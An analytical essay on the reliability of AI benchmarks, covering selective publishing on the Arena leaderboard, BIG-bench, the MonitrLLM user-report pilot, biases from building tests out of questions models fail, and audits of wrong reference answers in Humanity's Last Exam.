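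Arena is largely right about how much luck affects scores. For the best of 10 versions to gain 100 points, $\sigma$ would have to be about 65, far more than the noise in the ratings, so most of that gain would have to come from real differences between the versions. Arena's point about margins of error is weaker. They explain why identical copies got different scores, but a company that can publish the higher score benefits from that error.

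New votes won't correct another form of selection. If a company tests 27 versions that really differ and releases the one voters like best, that version will go on doing well with later voters. Arena thinks this is good because it helps the developer find its best model. But the process finds the model that best suits Arena's voters, and Llama 4 suggests that this can differ from the model the developer wants to release. Willison thought Arena's reply skipped the most interesting issue, that companies could withdraw versions without anyone seeing their scores. With those scores, readers could see how many attempts a good result took.

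The other large complaint was that some developers got far more data than others. Every battle gives a developer an example of what Arena's users ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. On some days a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with at most 3.3% for any model from the small company Reka. Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

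To test how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures containing different amounts of it. When the share of Arena data rose from none to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. It seems to have learned to please one audience, but Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 items and uses a language model rather than people as the judge. Singh and colleagues noted that ArenaHard's results correlate closely with Arena's own. However, that correlation comes from other models and might not hold for one trained specifically on Arena data.

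The two sides disagreed less than it seemed about open models' share of the data. Arena objected that the study put open-source models at only 8.8%, and said the correct figure for open models was 40.9%. The paper counts fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from open-weight ones (29.7%). Together they make 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

### Arena's rules and standing in 2026

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, which sets out its rules as of 30 April 2026, adopts some of them:

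| Recommendation | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Results for unreleased models go only to the provider |
| Limit the number of private versions, for example to three at once | Any provider may test several, as far as the system allows |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No such quota |
| Show most often the pairs whose ranking is least certain | Usually equal chances, with more battles for new and leading models |
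| List every retired model | A public list |

Arena now also marks a score as preliminary if it is based on votes from before the model's release, and keeps the label until enough new votes come in. This deals reasonably well with luck, and is in one respect stricter than Arena's original promise to label scores only if a provider had tested more than 10 versions at once. A developer that opens a model to Arena's users before its general release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, which should prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 episode. But outsiders still can't see how many versions a company tried or how the rejected ones scored.

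The site has become a large business. By mid-2026 it had more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes, according to Arena, and annualised revenue had reached $100 million. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the money comes from a paid evaluation service and that every major laboratory uses the leaderboard. In October, investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). At the same time, Arena released an "Alignment Index", intended to measure how AI departs from human values in real use.

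Arena is a limited example of users governing an evaluation. Visitors choose the questions and pick the winners for free, but a company decides which models to show them, which scores to publish and which conversations to pass on to developers. None of this proves that the rankings are biased, and Arena publishes the code that calculates them and part of the data.

### BIG-bench and everyday ideas of intelligence

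BIG-bench let contributors design whole tests, which Arena's visitors cannot do. Its organisers ran it as an open project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and propose changes to it. Synced's *444 Authors From 132 Institutions Release BIG-bench* describes two ways contributors could write a task. The simpler was a file of questions with target answers. The other was a short program that put questions to the model and scored its replies, which allowed for games and longer exchanges.

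The organisers of BIG-bench reviewed each submission, looking for new tasks that current models couldn't fully solve. They called the collection a "living benchmark" and planned to keep accepting tasks. *Beyond the Imitation Game*, the BIG-bench paper, lists 450 authors in its published version and describes 204 tasks, on subjects from biology and software to childhood development and social bias. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models* mentions tasks that involved playing chess, guessing a film from emojis and taking part in a mock trial. Human raters also tried the tasks and could search the internet for help. At the time, no model beat the best human on any task, though some beat the average person on a few.

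In *Human Tests for Machine Models*, Kohavi and Weichselbraun (2025) studied the project's GitHub repository using methods from ethnography and linguistic anthropology, the study of how people use language in social life. They found that contributors based tasks on lay understandings of language, thought and intelligence, and mostly didn't state their judgements about what would make a test meaningful. They trace these judgements to "language ideologies", widely shared beliefs about what language is and how it works, and argue that such beliefs affect both how people evaluate models and what they imagine models could become.

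The film task shows how this can happen, although the interpretation here is not theirs. Someone might see guessing a film from emojis as a test of abstract reasoning, but it also requires having heard of the film and knowing how people use emojis online. A person who grew up with different films could reason just as well and still score zero. The contributor may not have noticed this choice, because everyone they know would pass.

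Whether this counts against open contribution depends on what the contributor is judging. Users who say that a letter didn't suit their purpose are drawing on knowledge that nobody else has. But being a user gives them no special authority on psychology, so a puzzle they offer as a test of intelligence needs the same evidence of construct validity as one designed by a professional.

But professionals also have assumptions. *Human tests for machine models*, a conference paper by Weichselbraun and Kohavi, examines the ideas of language and culture behind the tests that computational linguists build. Opening a test to outsiders can at least bring other assumptions into contact with theirs. BIG-bench probably did this less than its size suggests, since contributing required some coding skill and its contributors came from research institutions and companies. A system for letting ordinary users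 define success would have to be much easier to contribute to.

### MonitrLLM

Ojewale and colleagues released such a system in August 2026. MonitrLLM is a free browser extension that runs alongside ChatGPT. After a conversation, the user can click a button and fill in a form with five fields:

1. a description of the conversation
2. its purpose
3. how it went
4. a link to it
5. a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5

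The system uses the link to fetch the full conversation and stores it with the answers. Users don't need an account and can view or delete their reports at any time. A group can change the questions on the form and adapt it to a different chatbot with a small edit to the code.

So far the researchers have reported on only one community, 26 students at a university in the north-eastern United States. For two weeks the students used ChatGPT as usual and reported conversations they thought worth reflecting on, good or bad. They submitted 206 reports, of which 194 still had a working link. Two researchers read each conversation and classified any failure. They counted a failure only if the student's note or rating showed that the goal had not been met, so a reply that looked fine to the researchers could still count as a failure.

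The average rating was 4.19 out of 5, yet 45 of the 194 conversations, about 23%, failed. The most common problem, in 15 cases, was that the model answered a different question from the one the student meant. One student wrote that it "talked in circles and did not consider other possibilities". In 10 cases, repeated attempts never produced a usable answer, and in 7, the model got facts wrong. In another 11, the student was dissatisfied for reasons the researchers couldn't identify.

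Most of these failures have little to do with attacks or exam knowledge. A security tester would rarely look for them, and a benchmark with fixed questions can't easily show that a model has misunderstood what a user wanted. Arena's voters could notice a misunderstanding, but their votes wouldn't record what it was. This is good evidence for asking users about their goals.

Students rated 79.9% of conversations 4 or 5, so the ratings alone already showed that about a fifth had gone less well. This makes the contrast between high satisfaction and frequent failure less striking than it sounds. The notes are more valuable for explaining what went wrong. One student exchanged 16 follow-up messages with the model and rated the conversation 4, but mentioned that about 10% of what the model had said was inaccurate.

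Ojewale and colleagues also found that conversations with follow-up messages failed 30.0% of the time, against 12.0% for single exchanges. They interpret long conversations as a sign of difficulty rather than productive use, which goes too far because 70% of the longer conversations did not fail. Students also followed up most often on coding, which normally takes several rounds and was one of the tasks that failed most.

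The pilot also supports the worry about facts. Conversations with factual errors got an average rating of 3.57, compared with 2.80 for those with misunderstandings. The researchers suspect that students only partly noticed the errors, and treat the count of 7 as a minimum. A student who completely believed a false answer would report a success. Users notice misunderstandings much more reliably than factual errors, so a test that relies on their reports needs a separate check of the facts.

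The figures describe reports that students chose to submit, so 23% isn't the failure rate across all their conversations. Ojewale and colleagues suggest adding a random sample of conversations for comparison. The pilot also covered only one chatbot, so it can't show whether another would have served these students better.

### Who sets the rules

The students decided whether each conversation had succeeded, but the researchers wrote the form and the categories of failure. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge this as a tension with their aims and recommend that future communities help decide what to measure before anyone collects data.

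*Global PIQA* gave its contributors more control over content, since speakers of many under-served languages wrote both the questions and the reference answers for their own languages. But the organisers decided in advance that each question would ask the model to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution. Speakers who mainly want to know whether a model can write a natural letter in their language could not have tested that with this format.

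There are good reasons to make some of these decisions centrally. A common format let the organisers compare results across languages. A community that chose its own tasks and scoring would learn more about its own needs but less about how it compared with others. Communities also disagree internally. Students and lecturers at the same university may have opposite views on whether a model that writes a whole essay has succeeded, and a form designed by one group would not record the other's objection. Even when users judge, someone has to decide which users to include before voting starts.

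Ojewale and colleagues add that the community must have the standing to act on what it finds, which software cannot provide. It also needs to know who owns the data and what the institution running the test owes to contributors. If nurses report that a model keeps misreading their notes, the hospital has to be willing to change the model or stop using it. Otherwise the nurses have only supplied data for someone else to use, much as Arena's voters do.

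## Do questions chosen because a model fails them compare models fairly?

Suppose three models answer the same 1,000 questions. Models A and B each get 200 wrong and model C gets 250 wrong, so C is the weakest. An organiser then builds a test from the 200 questions that A got wrong. B got 100 of those wrong, and C got 60 wrong. On the new test A scores 0%, B scores 50% and C scores 70%, so C ranks first despite being the weakest on the full set.

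A's zero will mislead few people, since the organiser chose the questions to produce it. The order of B and C is more likely to mislead, because neither was the target and the comparison between them looks fair. In fact it depends only on how far each model's errors overlap with A's:

$$\text{score of } M = 1-\frac{\text{failures that } M \text{ shares with } A}{\text{all of } A\text{'s failures}}$$

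This formula doesn't include the total number of questions that M gets wrong. If the models' errors were unrelated, B would score 80% on the questions A fails and C would score 75%, the same as on the full 1,000, so the filter would distort only A's result. But B shares 100 failures with A instead of the expected 40, perhaps because the two models learned from similar data, and this overlap lowers B's score to 50%.

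Language models often make the same mistakes, but their failures still differ considerably. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, especially if they are accurate or related. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), however, the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. So for about 83% of the questions that the best model failed, at least one weaker model had the right answer. A test made of only the questions it failed would have given the best model 0% and some weaker models higher scores.

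### Filtering against several models

The rule for keeping a question determines whether extra target models help. Suppose B and C share 60 failures, and all three models share 30.

| Questions kept | Number | A | B | C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 1,000 | 80% | 80% | 75% |
| Those A fails | 200 | 0% | 50% | 70% |
| Those at least two models fail | 160 | 19% | 19% | 44% |
| Those all three fail | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
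| Those at least one model fails | 460 | 57% | 57% | 46% |

Of the four filters, only the one that keeps every question at least one model fails ranks the models correctly. It discards only the questions that all three models answer correctly, so every failure stays in the test. The majority rule still puts C first because it discards the questions that only C fails, which account for most of C's errors. If every model must fail a question for it to be included, as in Humanity's Last Exam, the answers used to choose the questions can't be used to rank those models.

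Even the best of these rules favours models that were not used to choose the questions. Suppose that model D fails 200 questions in the full pool, 50 of which A, B and C all answer correctly. The rule would remove those 50, so D would fail only 150 of the remaining 460 questions and score 67%, ahead of A and B, although it is no better than they are on the full pool.

### Early experiments

The largest early experiment used models that are now long out of date. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, took two datasets on natural language inference and two on common sense, and filtered each against 18 models. They trained simple classifiers on the target model's internal representations and removed the questions that enough of these classifiers got right. They then tested separately trained versions of all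 18 models on the remaining questions. Bowman, one of the researchers, has argued against such tests.

Stronger targets generally produced harder tests. On MultiNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after the researchers filtered with the strongest target. The ranking of the models changed with the target, even among the models that weren't the target. A model used as the target never rose in the ranking and usually fell several places.

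Phang and colleagues offer chance as a less damaging explanation for some of this instability. After filtering with strong targets, all the models scored between about 35% and 45% on the inference tests, where guessing gives about 33%, so a few lucky answers could move a model several places in the ranking. On the common-sense tests, scores mostly stayed well above chance and stronger models still tended to rank higher. Chance can account for much of the change in rankings, but it can't easily explain why the target kept falling and never rose.

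The filter also favoured questions on which human labellers had disagreed, so a comparison between models depends heavily on the most contentious labels. Adding more target models wouldn't solve this, because the same pattern appeared with every target.

Bartolo and colleagues provide a similar comparison for questions that people wrote while a model was answering them. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on ordinary and adversarial questions together and measured how often each gave exactly the expected answer:

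| Test questions | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary SQuAD questions | 75.5% | 74.2% |
| Written to fool BiDAF | 57.7% | 59.8% |
| Written to fool BERT | 52.1% | 55.1% |
| Written to fool RoBERTa | 43.0% | 41.6% |

Each model scored lower than the other on the questions written to fool it. The gaps are small, partly because both models had trained on questions of the same kind. When they had trained only on SQuAD, RoBERTa scored 6.9 points higher than BERT on the questions written to fool BERT.

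Some of the failures were specific to one trained copy of a model. The researchers retrained each target model on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. The original copies had scored zero on their own test questions by design, but the retrained copies got 11.6% of them exactly right for BiDAF, 18.9% for BERT and 16.1% for RoBERTa.

### Good training data can make an unfair test

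The evidence is mixed on whether failures make good training data, a benefit that people who collect them often cite. That evidence also concerns training models rather than comparing them.

The best-controlled study is *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021). It randomly assigned paid workers to three groups. One wrote questions to fool the model BERT, another wrote questions to fool the model ELECTRA, and the third wrote ordinary questions with no model involved. All three groups saw the same passages and got the same base pay, with a 15-cent bonus for each question that fooled a model.

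Training on the adversarial questions usually raised models' scores on other adversarial tests but lowered them elsewhere. BERT did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside datasets after training on ordinary questions than after training on questions written to fool it. On one set of biomedical questions, it gave the exact answer 35.1% of the time after ordinary training and 23.5% after training on the questions that had fooled it.

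Workers who were trying to fool BERT also changed what they asked about. In three sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 in a random sample of those written to fool BERT and 50 of those that succeeded. BERT was probably good at dates, so workers learned to avoid them. Bowman and Dahl warned about this loss of coverage, which here began before anyone filtered the questions.

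Collecting adversarial data over more rounds can make it more useful for training. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) compares three ways of collecting inference examples about ten passages over 20 rounds. Some workers wrote examples without a model, some tried to fool a fixed model, and some tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Examples written without a model gave the best results for the first four rounds. By the end, the model trained on examples written to fool the retrained model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on examples written without a model.

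That improvement was on new statements about the same ten passages. On two outside datasets, the three methods performed about equally, so the researchers had not produced a generally stronger model. Adversarial examples also cost about twice as much each, though Wallace and colleagues still judged them better value.

Questions that a model fails can be useful for training even when they make a bad test, because training data only has to improve the model, not represent the task fairly. Developers can mix these questions with other data and check the result on a separate test. Wallace and colleagues used a separate test of about 1,000 examples that researchers wrote without a model in the loop. A test made only of questions that one model failed doesn't show whether that model is better or worse than another.

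### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) reports the most direct recent test. Li took stored answers to BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, then drew panels of models at random, used each panel to select questions by the rules of published benchmarks, and measured how much a model lost by being on the panel.

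One of these rules, from a harder version of MMLU called MMLU-Pro, removes a question if more than half of eight models answer it correctly. A model's own answer affects whether a question is removed only when exactly four of the other seven models are right. In that case, the rule removes the question if the model is right and keeps it if the model is wrong. When the model is scored on the same answers used for filtering, its effect on the selection can therefore lower its score but never raise it.

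Being on an eight-model panel lowered a model's score by 4.07 percentage points on BigCodeBench and 6.48 on MMLU. The reduction was only 0.39 points with 96 models on BigCodeBench and 1.03 points with 64 on MMLU. About a third of the reduction remained on BigCodeBench when Li scored the models on the same tasks in a different prompt format, using answers that had not been used to select the questions. When half of an eight-model panel came from one model family, other models from that family that were not on the panel lost 0.66 points.

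Li also examined the MMLU questions that MMLU-Pro had kept. Out of 2,775 pairs of models, 261 changed order, compared with 16 to 39 for random subsets of questions. Most of the changes involved models that were close to guessing on the remaining questions. Among models that scored at least 30%, where guessing gives 25%, 7 of 595 pairs changed order, no more than in random subsets. This supports Phang and colleagues' suspicion that much of the reordering is noise among models scoring near chance.

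The exception was the Llama 2 family, which had held four of the eight votes. When Li added models derived from those on the panel, 36 pairs changed order by more than chance could explain, and in every pair the model that fell behind was derived from Llama 2. People had also reviewed MMLU-Pro's questions after the filtering, so Li couldn't attribute the changes to the panel alone. The MMLU part of the study relies on models from the Llama 2 period, so its figures may not hold for today's leading models.

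Two studies of newer models found that filtering questions hardly changed how the models ranked. *MMGist* (2026) cut a pool of 23,250 questions, many of them about images, to 7,262 by removing those that models could answer through shortcuts or that had become too easy. Average scores for 27 models fell by 20.3 points, but the rankings before and after the cut had a correlation of 0.98, and the top three models stayed the same. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) varied how strongly a question had to provoke bias to be kept, and the ranking of leading models barely changed.

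Neither study built its test from the failures of one model. Removing questions that have become too easy is similar to removing only those that every model gets right, which preserved the models' order in the example. The bias study also tried a similar rule, keeping any question on which at least one model passed the cutoff. These results show that a harder test can still rank models well, but they don't show that a test built from one model's failures is fair to that model.

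Li's penalties are large enough to change the order of the top models. On *MMGist*'s full pool, the gaps between the four best models ranged from 0.8 to 2.9 points. A four-point penalty would have moved Gemini 3.1 Pro from first place to third.

### How far repeated rounds can go

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) prove in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* that progress on dynamic benchmarks can stall. They study an idealised version of Dynabench's rounds, in which contributors find all the current model's failures and developers train the next model on a mixture of ordinary data and every earlier model's failures. At the end, the models vote on each answer.

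Suppose that every model errs on at most 1% of the mixture it trains on, and that each part of the mixture has equal weight. The first model errs on 1% of ordinary inputs. Its failures make up half of the second model's training mixture, so the second can err on at most 2% of them, or it would exceed its 1% limit. The two models therefore make a mistake on the same input at most 0.02% of the time. The same reasoning puts the first and third models' shared errors at no more than 0.03%, and the second and third's at no more than 0.06%. A majority vote fails only when at least two models are wrong, so its error rate is at most

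$$0.02\%+0.03\%+0.06\% = 0.11\%$$

In general, three rounds reduce the error from $\epsilon$ to roughly $\epsilon^2$, but Shirali and colleagues proved that further rounds may bring no more improvement. As the mixture grows, a new model can again fail some earlier questions and still stay within its limit. They constructed cases in which the error never falls below $\epsilon^2/8$, no matter how many rounds follow or how the organisers weight the data.

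In simulations of the process on a set of images and on SNLI, the average error levelled off above zero, although a perfect solution existed. A more elaborate design treats a whole three-round process as one step in a larger process. This reduces the error to about $\epsilon^3$ but requires nine rounds of data collection, which few organisers would want to manage.

Wrong labels make the problem worse. If some labels are random, no model can learn to predict them, so contributors keep finding "failures" on those items. The proof shows that such items can become a substantial share of the data. Similarly, Phang and colleagues found that their filter favoured questions that people disagreed about.

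Stalling isn't inevitable, and in the 20-round experiment adversarial data pulled ahead only after the fourth round. The theory is also about whether models improve, not directly about whether a test ranks them fairly. But it gives reason to doubt that an organiser can fix a distorted collection simply by running it for longer.

### Possible remedies

The obvious remedy is to filter questions against several target models, and Li's results support this if the panel is large and drawn from many model families. Eight models are too few, especially if four are related. Leaving the targets and their relatives out of the ranking, or at least listing them separately, also helps. This is awkward for most organisers because the targets tend to be the models readers most want to compare.

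The ranking can still be wrong when ordinary questions are mixed in. In the opening example, if the questions A failed and the full pool each count for half of the marks, A scores 40%, B 65% and C 72.5%, so C, the weakest model, still comes first. A overtakes C only when the questions A failed count for less than 7% of the marks.

Weighting works better. An organiser can keep A's failures together with a random sample of the questions A got right, and weight the two groups by their shares of the original pool. B scores 50% on the failures and about 87.5% on the rest, so its overall score is

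$$0.2\times 50\% + 0.8\times 87.5\% = 80\%$$

This is B's true score. The same calculation gives 80% for A and 75% for C, apart from sampling error. Pollsters use the same method when they interview extra people from a small group. But the method requires a pool of questions collected before the filtering began, so it can't correct the scores on a test whose contributors wrote every question while trying to make a model fail.

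Keeping the questions from old rounds spreads the disadvantage of being a target over several models, but not necessarily evenly. RoBERTa models were the targets in two of the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, so an average over the rounds would still disadvantage them. Old rounds also become easy for newer models. On the questions written to fool BiDAF, RoBERTa soon scored 73.2% by word overlap, not far below people's 78.5%.

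Bowman and Dahl propose instead comparing how hard it is to find valid failures in each system, so that no single model is the target. Wallace and colleagues' results suggest that this measure responds to real improvement. The share of attempts that fooled the regularly retrained model fell over the 20 rounds, while the share for the fixed model stayed roughly level. But the rates also varied from round to round because some workers were better at fooling models than others.

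It is also unclear how to measure effort. Workers in *Beat the AI* fooled RoBERTa less often than BERT (44.0% versus 47.1% of attempts), but they spent longer on each task against BERT (an average of 722 seconds versus 686). An organiser would have to choose between attempts and time before seeing the results. Otherwise, anyone unhappy with the ranking could pick the other measure.

Such a competition would also need about 4,000 attempts per model to reliably detect the difference between 44.0% and 47.1%, according to the usual formula for comparing two percentages. The actual number would be higher because attempts by the same person aren't independent.

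### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could start with several thousand questions that people wrote without seeing any model's answers, and check the reference answers carefully. They would test about 30 current models from different developers, running each model several times. They would use some runs to choose which questions to keep and the others to score the models, so that the same chance error couldn't affect both the choice of questions and a model's score.

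Researchers would then filter the questions against each model alone, repeat this with panels of different sizes, and compare each resulting ranking with the ranking on a second ordinary sample. They would also need control tests of the same size and difficulty, with questions chosen without using the target's answers. If targets fell no further on the filtered tests than on the controls, and the other models kept their order equally well on both, the objection to filtering would be much weaker.

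This wouldn't cover tests like Dynabench, whose contributors can learn a model's weaknesses and write new questions to exploit them. Researchers would have to study those tests by assigning contributors at random to different target models, as Kaushik and colleagues did, with one group writing without a model. That study used two targets, took seven months and cost about $50,000. Thirty targets would probably be too expensive, but four or five from different developers might be enough to show whether being the target still lowers a model's rank.

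## Are the hardest contributed questions correct? The evidence from Humanity's Last Exam

Keeping only the questions that a model fails can produce a wrong ranking of models even when every reference answer is right. If some reference answers are wrong, it also raises the share of wrong reference answers in the test.

Humanity's Last Exam is the best-documented case. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, collected its questions from experts in late 2024. Four groups, including the organisers, have since looked for errors in it, and their results differ widely.

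### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (*Nature*, January 2026) describes how the two organisations and their contributors built the exam. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries wrote questions. Most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The exam covers over a hundred subjects, but 41% of it is mathematics. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird supports. Another asks for a translation of the Palmyrene text on a Roman tombstone. About three-quarters of the questions need a short exact answer, and the rest are multiple choice.

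Contributors had to submit an answer, a detailed solution, and their name and institution. The rules required unambiguous answers that experts in the field would accept, and barred open-ended questions and anything easy to look up. Prizes totaled $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

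The organisers first tested each question on several leading models. An exact-answer question advanced only if the models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if they did no better on average than guessing. If a model reached the right answer by bad reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for example by altering the number of answer choices. They logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

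Reviewers with graduate degrees then worked in two rounds. In the first, one to three of them scored each question against a standard rubric and suggested improvements to the contributor, which produced about 6,000 candidates. In the second, organisers and trained reviewers chose the final questions, some for the public exam and some for a private set to check whether developers had tuned their models to the public one. But reviewers did not have to verify a full solution if doing so would take more than five minutes, according to the organisers' preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025).

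The first public version had 2,700 questions. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the organisers invited people to report errors until 21 March 2025 and removed the questions that were correctly reported. They also looked for questions that a model got wrong without a search tool but right with one, and removed those that were easy to find online. They replaced some of the removed questions from a reserve and finalised the exam at 2,500 questions in April.

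### Why the difficulty check collects errors

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, and 50 of them have a wrong reference answer. A model solves 90% of the 950 sound questions, so the difficulty check removes 855 of them and keeps 95. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a correct answer from the model won't match the wrong reference answer. The share of faulty questions therefore rises from 5% of the submissions to about a third of what remains (50 out of 145).

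The better the model, the worse this gets:

| Sound questions the model solves | Sound questions left | Faulty questions left | Faulty share |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 98% | 19 | 50 | 72% |

In general, if a fraction $f$ of the submissions are faulty and the model solves a fraction $a$ of the sound ones, then

$$\text{faulty share} = \frac{f}{f+(1-f)(1-a)}$$

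This slightly overstates the problem, because the check removes a faulty question if the model makes the same mistake as the contributor or happens to choose the wrong option that was marked as correct.

Given the exam's totals, this effect could be large. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answers and all of them passed the check, they would account for 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that reached reviewers, or 27%. The true share could be higher or lower, particularly since many attempts were probably new versions of the same question.

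Human review should then remove some of the errors. In the example with the 90% model, if reviewers caught half of the faulty questions and rejected no sound ones, 25 of the remaining 120 questions (21%) would be faulty. The five-minute rule made it difficult to catch even half, because the hardest questions usually take the longest to check.

### What the auditors found

In July 2025, Skarlinski, Laurent and colleagues at FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, published *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*. They used human experts and their own software to compare the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions with published research. They found peer-reviewed evidence that directly conflicted with the answers to 29% (± 3.7 points) of the questions.

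FutureHouse describes that margin as a 95% interval, but it looks too narrow. A margin that small would require a sample of about 580 questions under the usual formula, but the exam has only about 450 in chemistry, biology and medicine, including those with images. If 3.7 points is instead the standard error, the 95% interval is roughly 22% to 36%.

One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The reference answer was oganesson. Scientists have made only five atoms of it, it would probably be a solid, and some chemists doubt that it counts as noble. A chemist could know all this and still not guess which answer the contributor wanted. Another question asked how long a single-dose ampule stays usable after opening in a sterile environment. The reference answer was one hour, but FutureHouse and an independent expert concluded that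 the American standard allows this only for vials, and that staff should use an ampule immediately.

Phan and colleagues responded by revising their preprint. They had experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions again, and found disagreement on about 18%. The figure would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to the one FutureHouse used. They estimated the disagreement rate for the whole public exam at 15.4%.

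They also argued that such rates are normal for difficult expert-level tests, and that doctors often disagree about complex health topics. Disagreement doesn't prove that an answer is wrong. But unlike doctors, who can't choose to see only patients whose diagnosis is certain, the exam's organisers could leave out any question that experts dispute, and were required to by their own rules.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined all 2,500 questions. They work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models compete with the models the exam ranks. Outside experts first judged whether each question, answer and solution was sound, and several models made eight attempts at each question. Alibaba's experts then made the final decisions and accepted 668 questions without changes.

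For questions that seemed repairable, two independent teams each proposed corrections, and Alibaba's experts chose between them or combined them, changing as little as possible. This produced 1,143 repaired questions. The auditors classified the other 689 as uncertain, for instance because experts still disagreed or nobody on the project had the right specialist knowledge.

The other 73% of the exam's questions did not necessarily have wrong answers. Many of the defects that the auditors looked for are less serious, such as ambiguous wording or garbled notation, and 10 of their 19 categories concern the contributor's worked solution rather than the question or answer. Score changes give a better idea of how many questions had serious faults. Eight models gained an average of 7 to 10 percentage points on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points on questions where the original wording or answer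 was wrong. If nearly all the overall gain came from those questions, they made up about a quarter of the questions tested.

The gains are weaker evidence that the repairs were correct, because the auditors consulted models' answers while deciding what to change. Experts who see several models agree on an answer may come to prefer it, and scores would then rise whether or not that answer was right.

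*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on the exam's 202 text-only physics questions, with up to five attempts at each. The model failed 98 of them on every attempt. Physics doctoral students examined all 98 and attributed 86 of the failures to the question or its reference answer, 4 to the grading and 8 to the model. Faulty questions or reference answers thus accounted for 88% of the failures, more than the highest share in the table above.

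GPT-5.6-Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the researchers removed the 86 questions that reviewers had judged faulty. Removing questions that a model fails raises its score whatever the reason for removing them. If the model had scored zero on all 86 and answered the rest as before, its score would have risen to about 82%. The higher score is therefore more accurate only if the reviewers were right about the questions.

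Two people reviewed 84 of the 98 questions and disagreed about 24. In 13 of these cases, one blamed the question and the other blamed the model, so a third reviewer decided. Reviewers could also consult an AI-generated preliminary review, which may have inclined some of them to side with the model. Even if the third reviewer wrongly blamed the question in all 13 cases, 73 faulty questions would remain, or 36% of the text-only physics questions. Nobody audited the questions that the model got right, so some of those may be faulty too.

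| Auditor | Questions examined | What counted as a problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Published evidence conflicts with the answer | 29% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagree | 18%, or 25% if one dissenter is enough |
| Phan and colleagues | Public exam | Experts disagree | 15.4% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | A flaw or serious doubt | 668 sound, 1,143 repaired, 689 uncertain |
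| Ansari and colleagues | 202 text-only physics questions | Wrong answer, ambiguity or missing assumption | At least 86, or 43% |

Much of the variation comes from what the auditors counted as an error. A physicist may fault a question for leaving out an assumption even if the answer is right under that assumption. An expert asked only about the answer might accept the same question. The subjects also differ, and error rates in physics may not apply to the humanities.

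Each auditor also had a reason to favour a particular result. The organisers would prefer a low error rate, FutureHouse builds software for this kind of checking, and Alibaba's models look better when scores rise. The Yale team suspected from the start that scores understated models' ability in physics. But even the organisers' estimate of 15.4% is more than one question in seven.

Ansari and colleagues also found faults in 30 of the 50 questions in another benchmark, *CMT-Benchmark*, where a second author had checked the problems that every model failed.

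### Scores and the noise ceiling

When the exam came out in January 2025, Scale AI reported that models answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.1%, and OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0%. The organisers acknowledged that these scores were low partly by design. Models still scored above zero because they may answer a question correctly on one attempt and not on another, and can guess at multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 later reached 25.3%. By late 2026, the top score on Scale Labs' leaderboard was 54.8%, with a margin of error of 1.9 points.

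Scale Labs now expects leading models to reach a "noise ceiling" on the original exam. This is roughly the score of a model that answers every sound question correctly and matches none of the wrong reference answers. If 15.4% of the reference answers are wrong, the ceiling is 84.6%. If FutureHouse's 29% applied to the whole exam, the ceiling would be 71%. For text-only physics, the ceiling is about 57% based on the Yale audit, and GPT-5.6-Sol was already fairly close at 47.3%. A score well above the ceiling would be suspicious because the model would have to reproduce wrong answers, perhaps because it had seen them in training.

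Errors in the answer key also make the score gaps between models smaller. If 29% of a test's listed answers are wrong and no model matches them, a real lead of 10 points shrinks to about 7.

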